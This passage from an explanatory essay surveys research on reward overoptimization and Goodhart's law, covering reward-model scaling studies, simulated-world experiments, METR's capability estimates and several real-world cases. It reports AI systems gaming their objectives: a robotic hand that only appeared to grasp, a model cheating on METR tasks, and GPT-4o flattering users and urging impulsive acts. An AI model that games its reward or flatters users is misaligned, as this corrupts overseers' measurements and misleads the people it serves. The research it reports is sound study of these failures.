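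The experiment could understate the harm. All the reward models had the same basic design, and the smaller ones learned from the gold model's choices, so they may share some of its mistakes. If so, human judges might have seen an earlier or steeper decline. Gao and colleagues also point out that people's choices can differ from what they want. In an earlier project, people trained a robotic hand by choosing between videos of its attempts to pick up a ball, and the hand learned only to look as if it was grasping the ball. An experiment that treats the judges' choices as the goal cannot detect that kind of failure.

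Stiennon and colleagues' experiment is therefore important, although it tested few levels of optimisation pressure and gives a rougher curve. People judged the summaries, and they also found that quality rose and then fell as the pressure increased.

### How often the goal falls

Neither experiment shows how common such declines are. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for them in a wide range of small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent crosses to reach a reward or a path along the edge of a cliff. These worlds are simple enough that the researchers could calculate exactly how well any behaviour serves the goal.

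In each world, the researchers generated a random goal and mixed it with an unrelated reward in different proportions to make ten metrics, ranging from very close to the goal to almost unrelated to it. They then increased the optimisation pressure from zero, where the agent moves at random, to the maximum, where it scores as high as possible on the metric.

Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 experiments, and in 19.3% of them performance on the underlying goal rose and then fell. That count includes falls of any size, so some may have been trivial. The researchers measured each fall from the peak, on a scale from the worst possible behaviour to the best, so the 19.3% is not a measure of how often the agent ended up doing worse than it would have by moving at random.

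The figure also depends on how the researchers built the worlds and the metrics. Metrics closer to the goal would have produced fewer declines, so the result does not mean that a fifth of real targets backfire. Still, pushing a flawed metric to its limit often caused no decline, even in worlds the researchers had designed to study the problem.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the declines geometrically. An analogy is a walker in a fenced field who wants to get as far north as possible but follows a compass that points north-east. At first, walking north-east also takes them north, so the metric and the goal improve together. Then they reach a fence that runs slightly south of east. They can still get further north-east by following the fence, but each step now takes them a little south. If the fence is long enough, they will end up south of where they started.

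The fences stand for the limits on what an agent can do, and the angle between north and north-east stands for the error in the metric. A smaller error makes a decline less likely, but more optimisation makes it more likely because the walker keeps meeting new fences that each turn them further from the compass direction.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising. If people know the largest possible angle between the metric and the true goal, they can calculate when the next step might start to reduce the true reward. In the simulated worlds, the rule prevented every such fall, but it also gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. The rule is cautious because it has to guard against every true goal within that angle of the metric, and in most of the experiments there was no fall to prevent. It also depends on the limit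 being correct, so it may not protect people if the metric is worse than they think.

### Newer language models

Developers have since found ways to train language models directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods have the same problem. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, even though there was no reward model to exploit. The study measured the goal by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the new answers to those in the training data.

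One possible cause of the decline was length, since training tends to make answers longer. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. This suggests correcting one known flaw in a metric may not help much if there are many others.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained from its choices have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Their answer is that the improvement in the goal is roughly proportional to

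√min{K, log M},

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons.

If K is smaller than log M, the developer could gain by optimising harder. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to support further improvement, and optimising harder only adds risk. The formula fitted the results closely, and it held for reward models of different sizes and with random errors added to the comparisons.

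Because of the logarithm, extra data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the developer's maximum gain by only about 41%. A developer who responds to a flawed metric by collecting more of the same data will therefore soon see little further improvement.

This formula levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' formulas turn down. Aouad and colleagues were looking for the largest improvement the data could support, so their result limits the possible benefit but doesn't measure harm. They also prove, in a simplified model, that with well-chosen comparisons the goal stays above its baseline however large K becomes. In that model, the reward model's errors don't tend to favour bad answers, the same condition that protects the baseline in the statistical models of selection. Recent models therefore still show a limit on useful optimisation, but whether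 going past it does serious harm depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

### What reduces the decline

The results above support using larger reward models and more comparisons. A third remedy is to use several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree, or lower the score when they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such methods reduced the harm. In one of them, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that using several models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

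If optimisation causes harm by producing answers unfamiliar to the reward model, new comparisons of those answers should help more than old comparisons. Developers can collect these from people and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and did not test the prediction.

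Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour did no more for the gold score than stopping training earlier would have, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The strength of the penalty also matters, since Stiennon and colleagues' summaries were good under a strong penalty and bad under a weak one. A penalty seems to work mainly by limiting optimisation pressure, and somebody still has to work out where the limit should be.

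### A metric that stops informing

In some recent cases, optimisation has made a metric nearly useless without any sign that the goal got worse. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

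The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, so the test no longer gives a useful estimate of what the model can do. This strongly supports the weak claim, but it does not show that the model's ability fell, since a model can become more capable and also cheat more often. An outsider who saw only the lower figure might mistake it for a decline, but the two figures come from scoring the same model in different ways.

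To test the strong claim here, researchers would have to train models under more and less optimisation pressure, then compare them on tasks where cheating is impossible. They would also need to define the goal. Cheating on a test may not affect a model's ability to write working software, but if the goal is software that customers can rely on, a model that has learned to make broken code pass its tests may be worse than a less capable one that doesn't cheat.

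### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measured approval in the moment, although the goal was answers that serve people well. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

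The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of these results, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI brought back the old version, so it clearly thought the new one was worse. That makes this a plausible case of a fall from an earlier peak in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But it is a case report, not an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward. It also didn't publish a measure of how well the two versions served people. And the case gives no reason to think that people would have been better off if OpenAI had never trained its models on human approval.

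### Social media feeds

Social media companies usually rank posts by engagement, or how likely people are to click, reply or share. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in 2023. They showed recruited users the posts that the algorithm had picked for them and the latest posts from accounts the users followed, which Twitter would have shown without the algorithm. They asked how each post made the users feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

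The algorithm picked more posts that were angry or hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked to those in the plain feed, but across all topics they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

Unlike many studies of social media, the audit compared the ranked feed with one that was not optimised for the metric. Whether ranking by engagement made things worse depends on the goal. It was slightly better than the baseline at showing people what they say they want, but not for politics. It also seems to have worked against the goal of having political opponents think better of each other. But the study measured reactions to individual posts, which may not add up to a lasting change in attitudes. What people say they want can also be a flawed measure of what is good for them.

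Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people fewer posts from the other political side. Choosing a metric closer to one goal therefore risked harming another.

### Advertising on an online radio service

In an experiment at Pandora, an American music-streaming service, Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nick Riabov randomly divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups, which heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The group with the most advertising heard more than twice as many adverts as the group with the least. The number of adverts per hour was the metric, in the sense that playing more of them brings in more money immediately.

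Time spent listening fell in a nearly straight line as the number of adverts rose, so even small increases reduced it. People in the groups with more adverts also listened on fewer days, and more of them had stopped using the service by the end. Listening time is a reasonable measure of what people get from a music service, so for listeners the result supports the strong claim. However, every group heard some adverts, so the experiment only compares lighter advertising with heavier.

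Playing more adverts could still earn Pandora more money. If doubling them from three an hour to six reduced listening by 8% (an invented figure), Pandora would play 84% more adverts in total. Heavier advertising also led more people to pay for a subscription without adverts, which benefits the company and perhaps those listeners too.

By the end of the long follow-up, the effect on listening was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown. People apparently tolerated more adverts for a while before gradually leaving. Companies often test a change for only a few weeks, when they would see nearly all of the extra revenue but only about a third of the lost listening.
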